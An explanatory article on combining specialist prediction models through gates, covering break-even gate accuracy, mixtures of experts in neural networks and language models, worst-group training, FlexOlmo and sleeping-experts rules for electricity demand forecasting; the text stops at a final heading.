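# Specialist models and the gates that decide when to trust them

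## Specialists, gates and global robustness

Some prediction systems combine several specialist models, each accurate only in certain circumstances, with a gate that chooses among them for each prediction. Such systems forecast electricity demand and epidemics, and others send each user's question to one of several language models. The whole system can be reliable in all circumstances even though no single model is. Its weak point is the gate, because if the gate chooses badly enough, the system does worse than one ordinary model used all the time.

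Suppose a baker decides every evening how many trays of bread to make for the morning. One forecasting model, fitted to ordinary working days, does well on those days and badly around public holidays. Another, fitted to holidays, does the reverse. Each is a *specialist*, a model that should predict well only under some conditions. A *condition* is a kind of situation in which a model's accuracy is roughly stable, such as a public holiday or, in other fields, a winter, a market panic or a type of question. A third model, fitted to all days together, is a *generalist*, meant for use under every condition.

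The *gate* is whatever determines which specialists to use for each prediction and how much weight to give each one. It may be a calendar, the baker's judgement or a trained neural network. A specialist is *awake* when the gate may use its forecast and *asleep* when the gate leaves it out. The *fallback* is what the bakery does when every specialist is asleep. On the morning after a flood, for example, the baker might use the generalist's forecast, repeat last week's order, or stay shut.

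A single model is *globally robust* if its error stays below a set limit under every condition considered. If the baker can tolerate being four trays out, a generalist that is three trays out on every kind of day is globally robust, and neither specialist is. Somebody has to list the conditions, and a model can pass on all of them and still fail under one they left out, such as the council closing the street.

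### The gating formula

Most of these systems fit one formula. Write x for the information available at the time of prediction (the date, the weather, yesterday's sales), fᵢ(x) for the forecast of model i, and gᵢ(x) for the weight that the gate gives to it. Then

prediction(x) = g₁(x) f₁(x) + g₂(x) f₂(x) + … + gₙ(x) fₙ(x),

or, for short, the sum over i of gᵢ(x) fᵢ(x). The weights are normally zero or positive and add up to 1.

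Under *hard selection* one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the bakery follows a single model each day. Under *soft weighting* several models share the weight. Under *abstention* every weight is 0, so the system makes no prediction, which is different from predicting zero trays, and the fallback takes over.

Soft weighting is often the cautious choice, because models that err in different directions partly cancel each other's errors. But it can also produce a compromise that none of the models predicted, which hard selection cannot. If the working-day model forecasts 8 trays and the holiday model 20, a gate that weights them equally produces a forecast of 14, which suits neither kind of day. The simplest soft weighting, the *equal-weight baseline*, ignores x and gives every model the same weight. Its forecast is the mean of all available predictions, or the median in a close variant. A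 gate is worth having only if it beats this baseline.

### What a gate can go on

The easiest evidence for a gate to use is a condition known in advance. The baker can look up public holidays years ahead, so a gate based on the calendar will rarely misclassify a holiday as a working day. Such a gate doesn't help with conditions that nobody has named or that start without notice.

A gate that relies on past losses needs no list of conditions. It records each model's errors and moves weight towards the models that have done well lately. The specialist aggregation rule that some electricity forecasters use does this, counting each specialist only over the rounds when it was active. The drawback is that the gate adjusts late, so on the first morning of a holiday it still favours the working-day model, which has the best recent record.

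A gate can also use features of the present input. For example, heavy advance orders may point to a holiday crowd before any loss is observed. The gate can use disagreement among the models too. If two forecasts that are usually within a tray of each other are suddenly twelve trays apart, at least one model is probably outside its condition, although the baker can't tell which from the gap alone.

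Last, a model may output its own confidence, as a probability or a range, and the system can abstain when that confidence falls below a threshold. This evidence is easy to obtain but somewhat unreliable. If a model is fitted only to working days, nothing in the fitting ensures that its confidence will be low on a holiday.

### When specialists beat a generalist

How good does the gate have to be? The numbers that follow are purely illustrative. Say that a specialist loses 1 tray a day under its own condition and 9 outside it, while the generalist loses 3 everywhere. Each day the gate selects one specialist, and with probability q it selects the right one. The expected daily loss is

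q × 1 + (1 − q) × 9 = 9 − 8q.

This falls below the generalist's 3 only if q is greater than 0.75. A coin-flip gate loses 5, and a gate that is right nine times in ten loses 1.8. The general break-even value is

q* = (L_out − L_gen) / (L_out − L_in),

where L_in and L_out are the specialist's losses inside and outside its condition and L_gen is the generalist's loss. Put differently, a right pick saves 2 trays against the generalist and a wrong pick costs 6, so the gate needs three right picks to pay for each wrong one. Specialists that fail harder raise the bar steeply. With a loss of 30 outside the condition, the gate would have to be right 93% of the time.

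Equal weighting does badly in this example. If one forecast is off by 1 tray and the other by 9, their average is off by 4 trays when they err in opposite directions and by 5 when they err in the same direction. The generalist's error is smaller than either.

A gate with a high q can still perform badly, though. Suppose four days in five are working days. A gate that always selects the working-day model, whatever the input, is right 80% of the time and loses 2.6 trays on average. That average is better than the generalist's, but the gate still loses 9 trays on every holiday, far more than the baker's limit of four. Low expected loss and global robustness are separate goals, and a system can achieve one without the other. q also doesn't show which days the gate gets wrong. A gate that errs mainly on the days when a wrong choice loses the most trays does worse than the formula suggests.

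Two measures show where a gate's performance falls between its best and worst cases. An *oracle* is a benchmark that uses information nobody has at prediction time. Here that information is which specialist will turn out right, and the oracle would lose 1 tray a day. *Regret* is the system's total loss minus the total loss of a chosen comparison. Over 100 days, a gate with q = 0.9 loses 180 trays on average, so its average regret is 80 trays against the oracle and minus 120 trays against the generalist.

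Now suppose the gate can decline to select a specialist. On six days in ten its evidence is clear and it is right 90% of the time; on the other four the evidence is murky and it is right only 40% of the time. If it must select a specialist every day, it is right on 70% of days, below the bar of 0.75, and the loss is 3.4. If it uses the generalist on the murky days instead, the loss drops to 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.28. The bar is still 0.75, but it now applies only to the days on which the gate selects a specialist. If the fallback is not the generalist, the fallback's loss replaces L_gen in the formula. For example, if the only alternative is to stay shut, which loses 5 trays, the bar is (9 − 5) / (9 − 1) = 0.5.

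A fallback can also reduce the loss from a wrong pick if someone notices the mistake in time. If an early-morning check catches half of the wrong picks and switches to the generalist's number, the average loss from a wrong pick falls from 9 to 6, and the break-even value falls to (6 − 3) / (6 − 1) = 0.6. If the same check also wrongly overrules one right pick in ten, L_in rises to 1.2 and the break-even value rises only to 0.625.

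### Where the idea comes from

The general problem goes back to the computer scientist John Rice, whose technical report *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (Rice, 1975) appeared in print the following year. Rice's model has a space of problem instances, a space of algorithms, and a mapping from each instance-algorithm pair to a measure of performance. With this mapping, one can select the best algorithm for each instance. In the modern definition given in COSEAL's *Algorithm Selection*, the goal is to find the rule with the best *expected* performance over a distribution of instances. The break-even sum above uses the same standard.

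The gain can be large. In one track of the 2014 SAT Competition, a contest between programs that decide whether a logical formula has a solution, the best of 35 programs solved 77% of 300 formulas. An oracle that chose the best program for each formula would have solved 92%.

Real selectors have to predict the mapping from features of the problem, and good features are hard to find. Ali, Budka and Gabrys (2020), in *A Review of Meta-Level Learning*, list problem representation as one of the key challenges. They add that trial and error, which often works well enough on static data, is not normally feasible when data arrive in a stream and keep changing.

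Rice took the algorithms as given. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) instead described the *mixture of experts*, which trains the specialists and the gate together, so that training also produces the division into conditions. The specialists ("experts") are small neural networks, and the gate is another network whose outputs are positive and add up to 1.

The trick lies in the error function. Earlier systems compared the desired output d with the blend of all the experts' outputs, so each expert learned to cancel whatever error the others had left, and many experts ended up at work on every case. Jacobs and colleagues instead had the gate pick one expert at random, with probability pᵢ for expert i, and charged each expert for its own distance from d. In the version that worked best, the error on a case is

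E = −log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²),

where oᵢ is the output of expert i. Gradient descent on E corrects each expert in proportion to its share of the sum. Take two experts with equal gate weights and squared errors of 1 and 4. Their shares are about 82% and 18%, so the case mostly trains the expert that already fits it better. Meanwhile the gate shifts weight towards the same expert for similar inputs. Small early differences grow, and the experts drift apart into different regions of the problem.

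They tested this on four vowels spoken by 75 people, using 50 speakers for training and 25 for testing. Each vowel was described by its first two formants, the resonant frequencies that distinguish one vowel from another. They compared mixtures of 4 or 8 very simple experts, each able to draw only a straight boundary, with single networks of about the same size. All of them classified 90% of the test cases correctly, but the mixtures learned faster, reaching the training target in about 1,100 passes through the data, against 2,200 to 2,400 for the single networks. Some experts learned to separate one pair of easily confused vowels, while others separated the other pair. In every run, all but two or three experts ended with a weight of almost zero.

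So the founding experiment did not show that specialists predict better than a generalist, only that they learned faster, and even the speed may depend on the set-up. An informal, unreviewed re-run, cybertronai's *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, reproduced the division of the vowels but not the twofold speed-up. (It did find higher average test accuracy than a single network of matched size, which the original had not.)

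A harder version of the task, with ten vowels, gave better evidence on accuracy. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton (1991) gave the experts only the formants and varied the gate's input. The single network received all the same information as one combined input. The table shows the share of vowels each system misclassified for speakers who were not in its training data.

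| Information for the gate | Mixture | Single network |
|---|---|---|
| Formants only | 15.1% | 23.3% |
| Man, woman or child | 13.5% | 18.4% |
| Speaker's range of formants | 12.8% | 16.2% |
| Speaker type and range together | 6.2% | 16.1% |
| Speaker identity, new speakers matched by three trial vowels | 6.4% | no result |

These rows cover most of the kinds of evidence described earlier. The speaker's type is a condition known in advance, the formants are features of the present input, and the trial vowels are a short record of past losses. For the trial vowels, the experimenters used three of each new speaker's utterances to choose an expert, then tested it on the other seventeen. This worked nearly as well as choosing by the richest description of the speaker.

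The mixture outperformed the single network in every comparison. Overfitting does not explain the gap, since the single networks did worse on their own training data than the mixtures did on new speakers. But part of the widest margin, 6.2% error against 16.1%, comes from the training method. Nowlan and Hinton built that mixture in stages, first training three experts on speaker type and then specialising copies of them, and they found no comparable procedure that worked for the single network. That comparison also used the range of formants across all of a speaker's recordings, which a live system would not have at the first word.

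### The "experts" inside language models

The phrase "mixture of experts" now appears mostly in descriptions of large language models, where it easily misleads readers. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. A mixture-of-experts layer has many small networks, called experts, side by side where an ordinary layer has one. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes the standard method. A router multiplies the token's internal representation by a learned matrix, turns the resulting scores into probabilities, keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their weighted outputs. This is the same gating formula as before, now applied to every token in every mixture-of-experts layer.

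The purpose is mainly to save computation. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* describes a model with 128 experts, 4 of them active for each token, so each token uses about 6 billion of the model's 119 billion parameters. Some routing doesn't depend on competence. In the model that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, the first few layers assign experts by a fixed hash of the token's identity number, so the same token always gets the same experts in those layers, whatever the text is about. Training also commonly penalizes uneven use of experts, because otherwise a few tend to receive nearly all the tokens. Jacobs and colleagues could let surplus experts go unused, but in a large model that wastes capacity.

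Researchers disagree about whether these experts specialise by subject. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) grouped exam questions into nine fields, from mathematics to law, and compared the experts that three models used most in each. The sets were nearly the same, with an average overlap of about 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. Some of this overlap may reflect the shared format, because the questions were all multiple-choice and the measurement came by default from the last token of each.

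In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) had a language model label hundreds of experts and found that they specialise in small operations, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Lasy and colleagues see less order. For each expert, they took the twenty features of the text that best predicted its selection and grouped them by meaning. If an expert covered one coherent subject, its features would all fall into one cluster, while by chance they would spread over about 17. The average in the two models tested was about 11.

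Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They identified the 6.25% of neurons within the experts that contributed most in each domain. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared only 15–24%. The neurons for one domain are scattered across experts that serve several domains, yet the router tends to select the experts that hold more of them. This tendency was slight in one of the six models and marked in the others. They also found that multiple-choice and free-form text on the same subject use rather different neurons, which gives some support to the concern about format.

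For the question of trust, the dispute matters less than what the experts in these layers produce. Herbst and colleagues explain that an expert's output is an update to the model's running internal state. It is not a forecast that anyone could score by itself, so nobody can measure L_in and L_out for it, and the break-even calculation does not apply. The calculation can apply to a router that picks among complete language models, because each model gives answers that people can mark. The level at which routing happens also seems to affect how experts specialize. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that one routing decision per input tends to group experts by topic, while token-by-token decisions produce much finer divisions.

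## The alternative of one model for every condition

A system needs a gate only if no single model is good enough under every condition. The alternative is to train one model to do as well as possible under the condition it handles worst. The system then doesn't have to identify the current condition before predicting, and it can't pick the wrong model, but it usually loses some accuracy under the common conditions.

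### Training for the worst group

A standard test of this design is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, and a neural network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so a network can do well by using the background and ignoring the bird, but it then fails on the exceptions. The smallest of the four combinations of bird and background, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

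Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the images. A network could misclassify all 56 of those waterbirds and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. Worst-group training, or *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), instead looks for the network parameters θ that solve

min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ],

where L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and scales its corrections to the network by those weights. They look like a gate's weights, but they exist only during training. The finished network receives a picture and no group label.

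The new objective did not help much by itself. A large network can fit every training image perfectly, including the 56, which brings both the average loss and the worst-group loss close to zero and leaves no trade-off between them. With standard settings, group DRO correctly classified 76.9% of new images in the worst group, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training. On CelebA, a test of hair colour in celebrity photographs where blond men are rare, the two methods tied at 41.1%.

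The large gains came when Sagawa and colleagues kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, by stopping training early or heavily penalising large parameters. Under the heavy penalty, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell to 21.3% with ordinary training, because a network that cannot fit everything stops fitting the rare cases first. With group DRO, it rose to 84.6%. Small groups also overfit more, so they added C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g images, which raised group DRO's accuracy to 90.5%. The table gives accuracy after a wider search for the best settings. MultiNLI, the third test, asks whether one sentence follows from another.

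| Test | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 47.8% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 66.4% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group by 27.7 points but lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points, more than doubling the average error from 3.0% to 6.5%. If the limit is a 10% error rate in every group, the group DRO network is globally robust and the ordinary network is far from it. The average weights each group by its share of the training data. If waterbirds on land became common enough, the group DRO network would have the better average too.

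A simpler remedy is to train on examples from the rare groups more often. This nearly matched group DRO on Waterbirds, with 88.0% accuracy in the worst group and 95.1% on average, but on MultiNLI it did worse than ordinary training on both measures. Sagawa and colleagues compared only ways of training a single model, so their Waterbirds results show how much average accuracy such a model loses when trained for robustness, but not whether a gated system of specialists would lose less.

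### Later work on the price

Since those figures were published, newer methods have nearly closed the gap between the worst group and the average. A comparison in *SAGE* (2026) lists deep feature reweighting at 92.9% in the worst Waterbirds group and 93.3% on average. This method trains a network normally, discards its last layer and fits a new one on a small set with equal numbers from each group. However, 93.3% is no higher than the average that group DRO reached in 2019. The newer method needs far fewer group labels, but the common groups may still lose about as much accuracy as they did with group DRO.

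In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that replacing the last layer helps so much mainly because the groups are balanced in the set used for refitting. When that set was as imbalanced as the training data, the new layer did no better than the old one. They had started with a theory about the geometry of trained networks, but their experiments did not support it. The method works only if the network has already learned to recognise the birds and its last layer merely relies too much on the background.

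Improving worst-group accuracy may reduce ordinary accuracy less in larger pretrained networks. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports that its worst-group gains came with an average loss of 1.8 points of ordinary accuracy in a large version of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions.

In some set-ups, worst-group accuracy can be raised without lowering the average. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) includes a method that focuses on the examples with the highest losses and needs no group labels. On Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy from 64.9% to 73.1% and left the average at 90.7%. (Ordinary training also averages 90.7% in this paper but 97.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' test, so the two papers probably weight the groups differently.) In a harsher version, where the training images contain no exceptions to the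 usual pairing of bird and background, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 46.4% to 58.0% and the average from 74.8% to 79.0%. Group DRO cannot help in the harsher version because it needs at least a few examples of every group.

Results outside Waterbirds are mixed. On CivilComments, where a model classifies online comments as toxic or not toxic, *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) raised worst-group accuracy from group DRO's 42.5% to 48.5%, while average accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.9%. These models used fixed, rather crude text features, which may explain why even the higher worst-group accuracy is so low. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) found no considerable trade-off between subgroup and overall performance when researchers added data from other sources to two intensive-care datasets. This is roughly what one would expect, because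 adding new examples need not reduce the influence of the common groups the way reweighting a fixed set does.

The more serious objection to worst-group training is that somebody has to name the groups. The list doesn't have to be perfect. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, and the network still reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% with ordinary training. But the makeup of a group can also change. Most methods tested in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy when the mix of species among the rare birds shifted, even though bird type and background still defined the same four groups.

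In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested correction methods with little data and very few rare cases in both the training and validation sets. With so few rare cases to check against, choosing a model or its settings became unreliable. Waterbirds avoids this problem because Sagawa and colleagues deliberately gave its validation set as many landbirds on water as on land, and did the same for waterbirds. Delzer and Bender also found that people often cannot label the groups by hand, and that an automated tool for labeling them struggled with complex features and severe imbalance.

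A robust single model therefore depends on a list of conditions just as a calendar gate does, but only during training.

### Specialist and generalist language models

For language models, the case for a single model rests more on scale than on worst-group training. In 2023 Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model, on a mixture that was about half financial text. GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, did better on most of the publicly available finance tasks for which both have results. This counts against specialist models, but the comparison was not controlled. OpenAI never published GPT-4's size or training data, so nobody can say how much of its lead came from generality and how much from a bigger budget.

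*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), by a team led from the Allen Institute for AI, came much closer to a controlled comparison. FlexOlmo is a language model for organisations that want to contribute training text but cannot hand it over. They all start from the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters. Each organisation copies the model's feedforward networks (the parts that a mixture-of-experts layer has several versions of), places the copy beside the frozen original, and trains only the copy on its own text. Because every copy learns to work with the same original, the copies can later work with one another.

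The gate needs no pooled data either. Each owner contributes a vector that starts as the average of numerical summaries of its documents and then changes as the owner's copy trains. The router is a stack of these vectors and scores each token against all of them. An owner can withdraw its text by deleting its copy and vector. Each copy serves as an expert on a definite subject because it learned from one owner's text.

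For comparison, Shi and colleagues trained stand-alone specialists on the separate datasets. They also trained two versions of a single mixture-of-experts model on the combined data. One used the same training compute as FlexOlmo, which was enough for half the data. The other used twice the compute and all the data. The table gives scores from the smaller experiment, which used public text and three specialist datasets. The last column is the average across eight test categories.

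| Model | Maths | Code | Exam questions (MMLU) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.1 | 1.0 | 57.0 | 36.9 |
| Maths specialist | 50.4 | 18.1 | 51.1 | 42.5 |
| Code specialist | 6.0 | 22.4 | 30.0 | 27.5 |
| Educational-text specialist | 13.1 | 4.3 | 57.7 | 37.2 |
| Router that picks one model per question | 41.5 | 20.7 | 50.0 | 40.8 |
| FlexOlmo | 50.7 | 17.3 | 59.9 | 47.8 |
| One model, same compute, half the data | 49.4 | 22.2 | 57.8 | 46.3 |
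| One model, double compute, all the data | 53.4 | 27.0 | 63.1 | 51.5 |

Each subtask had only 100 questions, so gaps of a point or two mean little. By that standard, the maths and code specialists tie with the equal-compute generalist in their own fields, though each took only part of that compute to train. They score lower than the double-compute generalist. Specialists can also do much worse outside their fields. The code specialist scores 30.0 on the exam questions, compared with 57.0 for the public model it started from.

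The router in the table is a language model that reads each question and sends it to one model. It averages 40.8, which is less than the maths specialist achieves when it answers everything. A second version with a different router did slightly worse. Suppose instead that an oracle had chosen the best of the four separate models for each category. On these scores it would have averaged 46.4. FlexOlmo beats even that, presumably because it can combine several experts within one answer. The double-compute generalist is five points above the oracle, so no gate that assigned whole categories to these four models could have caught it. (An oracle that chose afresh for every question might have.)

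Which model scores higher depends on what the comparison holds equal. At equal training compute, FlexOlmo leads the single model by 1.5 points. When both use the same data and the single model is allowed twice the compute, FlexOlmo trails by 3.7 points. Shi and colleagues call this a slight shortfall, which seems an understatement given that the gap on code is almost ten points.

A second experiment started from a stronger public model and added maths and code experts. FlexOlmo averaged 52.8, against 49.8 for OLMo-2 7B, a generalist trained further from the same checkpoint with equal training compute. But FlexOlmo takes 2.5 times as much computation to run. A generalist that used as much computation to run might have matched FlexOlmo's score, but the experiment did not include one.

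The largest version, with all seven specialist datasets, averaged 52.4, against 47.6 for the best earlier method of combining the specialists. It still scored lower than the relevant specialist in maths (48.5 against 53.1), code (17.2 against 21.0) and poetry (62.2 against 67.5). No single model trained on all eight datasets was available for comparison.

### A small test from medicine

A more recent comparison used blood tests and small models that were not language models. In the single-author preprint *Model of Models*, Howell (2026) trained a network that takes a few labelled examples of a task and produces the parameters of a tiny specialist for it. One task was to separate healthy people from people with liver disease using 12 blood markers and 16 examples. Howell scored each method by how often it ranked a random patient above a random healthy person. The generated specialist scored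 0.966 and TabPFN, a strong general model for tables of data, scored 0.967. But TabPFN has to process the examples again for every new query, while the specialist can be reused in milliseconds.

The result did not carry over to text. Howell gave a small language model 512 bytes of a document and measured how well it predicted what came next. The general model needed 1.645 bits per character with the passage in view and 1.814 without it. A specialist generated from the passage needed 1.789, recovering only about 15% of the benefit. Fine-tuning on the passage gave 2.557, worse than ignoring the passage. Scale did not help over the small range Howell tried. In repeated runs, the recovered share was 14% for a 5-million-parameter model and 11% for a 15-million-parameter one. These results suggest that a specialist can replace a generalist with little compute when a few quantities describe the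 task, but does so much less well when the task is as varied as ordinary text.

### The argument about better generalists

The argument against specialists is that generalists keep improving. As a generalist improves, a gate must choose more accurately for the combined system to match the generalist alone. Once the generalist equals every specialist in that specialist's field, even a perfect gate can't improve the results. Using a single model also saves the operator the work of testing many models and avoids the delay of routing between them.

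Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue against relying on a single model in *Beyond Monoliths*, a position paper that proposes "Expert Orchestration". Models called judges rate other models on qualities such as factual accuracy, legality or bias, and a router uses the ratings to send each question to a suitable model. (Six of the ten authors work at Martian, a company that develops routers.) Quirke and colleagues argue that no single model can be best at everything, because fixing a model in one field tends to make it worse in another. They say a specialist is easier to fix because it has fewer kinds of input to test and clearer right answers, and that improving one specialist leaves the others unchanged.

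They also address the objection that generalists, especially with tools, are already good enough. They argue that specialists consistently outperform generalists in high-stakes or knowledge-intensive fields, that running a huge model on simple questions is wasteful, and that a system of separate parts is easier to oversee and govern than one large model. Their argument depends mostly on the claim that specialists perform better, but they cite nothing for it at that point. The BloombergGPT comparison goes against it, and FlexOlmo's specialists only tied with a generalist of modest budget.

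Quirke and colleagues also rely on analogies from other fields, including David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties gain by specialising even if one of them is better at everything. That argument depends on the better party having limited time. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still leave the typing to him, because she can't operate and type at once. A model, however, can run in as many copies as the hardware allows. Only the argument about cost still applies to models. It is a good argument even if the large model is better at every task, because hardware is limited too and a small model may answer an easy question just as well.

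The two sides are also less opposed than the title *Beyond Monoliths* implies. The proposed router can choose a generalist, and Quirke and colleagues accept that many specialists will be adapted from general models, so a better generalist would often lead to better specialists. The value of a specialist depends on whether adaptation still improves on the general model in that field, and whether the gate can identify the questions where it does.

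### What would decide it

The clearest evidence for the generalist would be a single model that matches every specialist in its own field, given the same data and the same compute for training and inference. In FlexOlmo, a single model trained with double the compute beats the maths and code specialists in their own fields, but it used far more compute than either. The decisive evidence for specialists would be a system with a working gate that beats the generalist under those equal conditions and doesn't fall behind it in any field. FlexOlmo partly meets this standard, since it beats the single model overall at equal training compute but trails it by five points on code.

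However, if the data owners refuse to pool their text, nobody can train the generalist that scored 51.5. The only generalist available is then the public model, which scored 36.9, well below FlexOlmo's 47.8.

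## Electricity demand forecasters that work only part of the year

Choosing which model to use is often easier in electricity demand forecasting than in FlexOlmo, where the router has to select an expert based on each token. Electricity demand depends on heating, working hours and holidays, so a model's engineers usually know from the calendar when its forecasts will be poor and can switch it off for those days. The gate then only has to divide the weight among the active models.

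In *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012), Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues tested several such gates on data from Électricité de France (EDF), the country's main electricity supplier. Storing electricity is expensive, so a supplier has to match production to demand at every moment. Overestimating demand wastes production, and underestimating it risks blackouts. EDF therefore needs a forecast at noon every day for each of the next 48 half-hours.

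### Regret over awake rounds

A specialist's average error is a poor guide to its value. Suppose one specialist forecasts only on 100 mild days and misses by 1 gigawatt (GW) each day, while the whole system misses by 0.8 GW on the same days. Another forecasts only on 100 bitterly cold days and misses by 3 GW, while the system misses by 3.5 GW. The second specialist probably deserves more weight despite its larger average error, because it beats the system on the days it forecasts and the first does not.

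In 1997 Freund, Schapire and colleagues, in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, turned this comparison into a definition. One of their applications was sorting news articles by subject, with a separate specialist for each word that is awake only when the word appears in the article. Since there may be no specialist that is awake for every article, comparing the system's total loss with the total loss of the best specialist makes no sense. The regret against specialist j instead covers only the rounds when j was awake:

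R(j) = Σ [ loss of the system in round t − loss of j in round t ], summed over the rounds t in which j is awake.

In the example above, if loss is the size of the error, the regret is −20 against the first specialist and +50 against the second. A weakness of this measure is that it does not penalize a specialist that makes no forecast on any difficult day.

### The specialist aggregation rule

Freund and colleagues also gave a rule that keeps this regret small, and Devaine and colleagues simplified its analysis. Every model starts with weight 1/N, where N is the number of models. Each round then has three steps.

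1. Average the forecasts of the awake models in proportion to their weights.
2. Once the true demand is known, multiply the weight of each awake model by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is its loss in that round.
3. Multiply all the awake weights by one common factor, so that they add up to the same total as before step 2. Leave the sleeping weights alone.

The number η is the *learning rate*. The larger it is, the more strongly the weights react to each loss.

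In an example with η = 1, models A, B and C each start with a weight of 1/3. In the first round, A and C are awake, with losses of 0.1 and 0.9, and B is asleep. Step 2 reduces A's weight to 0.302 and C's to 0.136. Their combined weight falls from 0.667 to 0.437, so step 3 multiplies both weights by 1.525 to restore the total. A ends with about 0.460 and C with about 0.207, while B still has 0.333. If only A and B are awake in the next round, A supplies 58% of the forecast and B supplies 42%.

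*Sleeping Experts*, a set of lecture slides from Royal Holloway, University of London, describes the idea behind B's treatment as letting a sleeping expert "follow awake ones". In the example, all three weights are the same as if B had been awake with a loss of 0.422, which is a kind of average of the other two losses. A winter specialist therefore keeps its spring weight until it wakes in autumn.

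The rule comes with a guarantee. Suppose every loss lies between 0 and L, and the loss function is convex, which means that an average of two forecasts never loses more than the average of their two losses. Then after T rounds the regret against every specialist is at most

(ln N)/η + ηL²T/8.

A small η makes the first term large because the weights take a long time to move. A large η makes the second term large because they overreact. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / (L²T)), which brings the bound down to

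L √((T/2) ln N).

With three models and L = 1, the bound is about 23 after 1,000 rounds and 74 after 10,000, so the bound on average regret per round falls from 0.023 to 0.007. It requires no assumptions about weather or consumers, and holds for any sequence of outcomes and any sleeping timetable, even one an opponent designed to make the system fail.

The proof links regret to weight. In a round when j is awake, the system's loss can exceed j's loss by at most (1/η) ln(w_new / w_old) + ηL²/8, where w_old and w_new are j's weights before and after the round. In the worked example, the system lost at most 0.5 and A lost 0.1, so the gap was at most 0.4, which is within the limit of 0.322 + 0.125 = 0.447. Whenever the system does much worse than j, j's weight has to grow. That weight starts at 1/N and can never exceed 1, so the logarithms add up to at most ln N. When j is asleep, its weight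 doesn't change, so those rounds add nothing to the sum.

The guarantee is weak for specialists that are rarely awake, because T counts all the rounds. With 24 models, 320 rounds and L = 1, the bound is about 22.5. A specialist awake in only 20 of those rounds can't beat the system by more than 20, so the bound adds no information. Another rule gives each specialist its own learning rate, and the bound for each specialist depends on the number of rounds when it was awake. Devaine and colleagues found this rule no more accurate in practice than a simpler one and dropped it.

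### Credit for moving the forecast the right way

The rule so far is designed to match the best single specialist, although a mixture is often better. Suppose model P forecasts demand of 63 GW, model Q forecasts 55, and actual demand is 60. A system with 7/8 of its weight on P and 1/8 on Q forecasts 62. P has a smaller squared error than Q (9 against 25), so the rule shifts more weight to P. But more weight on Q, the worse model, would have improved the forecast. Weights of 5/8 on P and 3/8 on Q would have given exactly 60.

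The *gradient trick* deals with this by redefining a model's loss as its forecast multiplied by the slope of the system's own loss. For squared error, the slope is twice the system's error, here 2 × (62 − 60) = 4, so P's loss is 252 and Q's is only 220. Q gains weight, because a larger share for Q would have lowered the system's forecast towards the truth. The rule is now meant to match the best fixed mixture of models, which is at least as good as the best single model.

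### Fixed share

All these rules can be slow to restore weight to a model that improves after a long run of poor forecasts. Suppose the model's weight has shrunk to one billionth of the total, and conditions then change so that its loss is 0 in every round while its rivals' loss is 1. With η = 1, it needs 21 rounds to regain half the total weight.

The *fixed-share rule*, which Herbster and Warmuth published in 1998, prevents weights from getting so small. Gaillard and Goude, in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating experts*, give its simplest form, for K models that are always awake. After the usual update for losses, every model's weight becomes

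(1 − α) × (its updated weight) + α/K,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With three models and α = 0.05, no weight can fall below 1/60, and the model in the example above needs only 4 rounds to pass one half. The price is that in quiet times the rule keeps giving some weight to models that don't deserve it.

Devaine and colleagues adapted fixed share to specialists. When a model falls asleep, the rule divides its weight equally among the models that are awake in the next round. Models that stay awake contribute a fraction α of their weight, which is divided the same way. A specialist therefore loses its record when it falls asleep. Under the specialist aggregation rule, B returned with its earlier weight of 1/3. Under fixed share with α = 0.05, if B joins two models that are both staying awake, it starts with only 1/60 and has to regain the rest, though it can do so quickly.

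The guarantee now compares the system with the best *sequence* of models, such as one model until November, another until March and a third after that. The allowed regret grows with the number of switches in the sequence, so the bound is useful only if switches are few compared with the number of rounds.

### The French test

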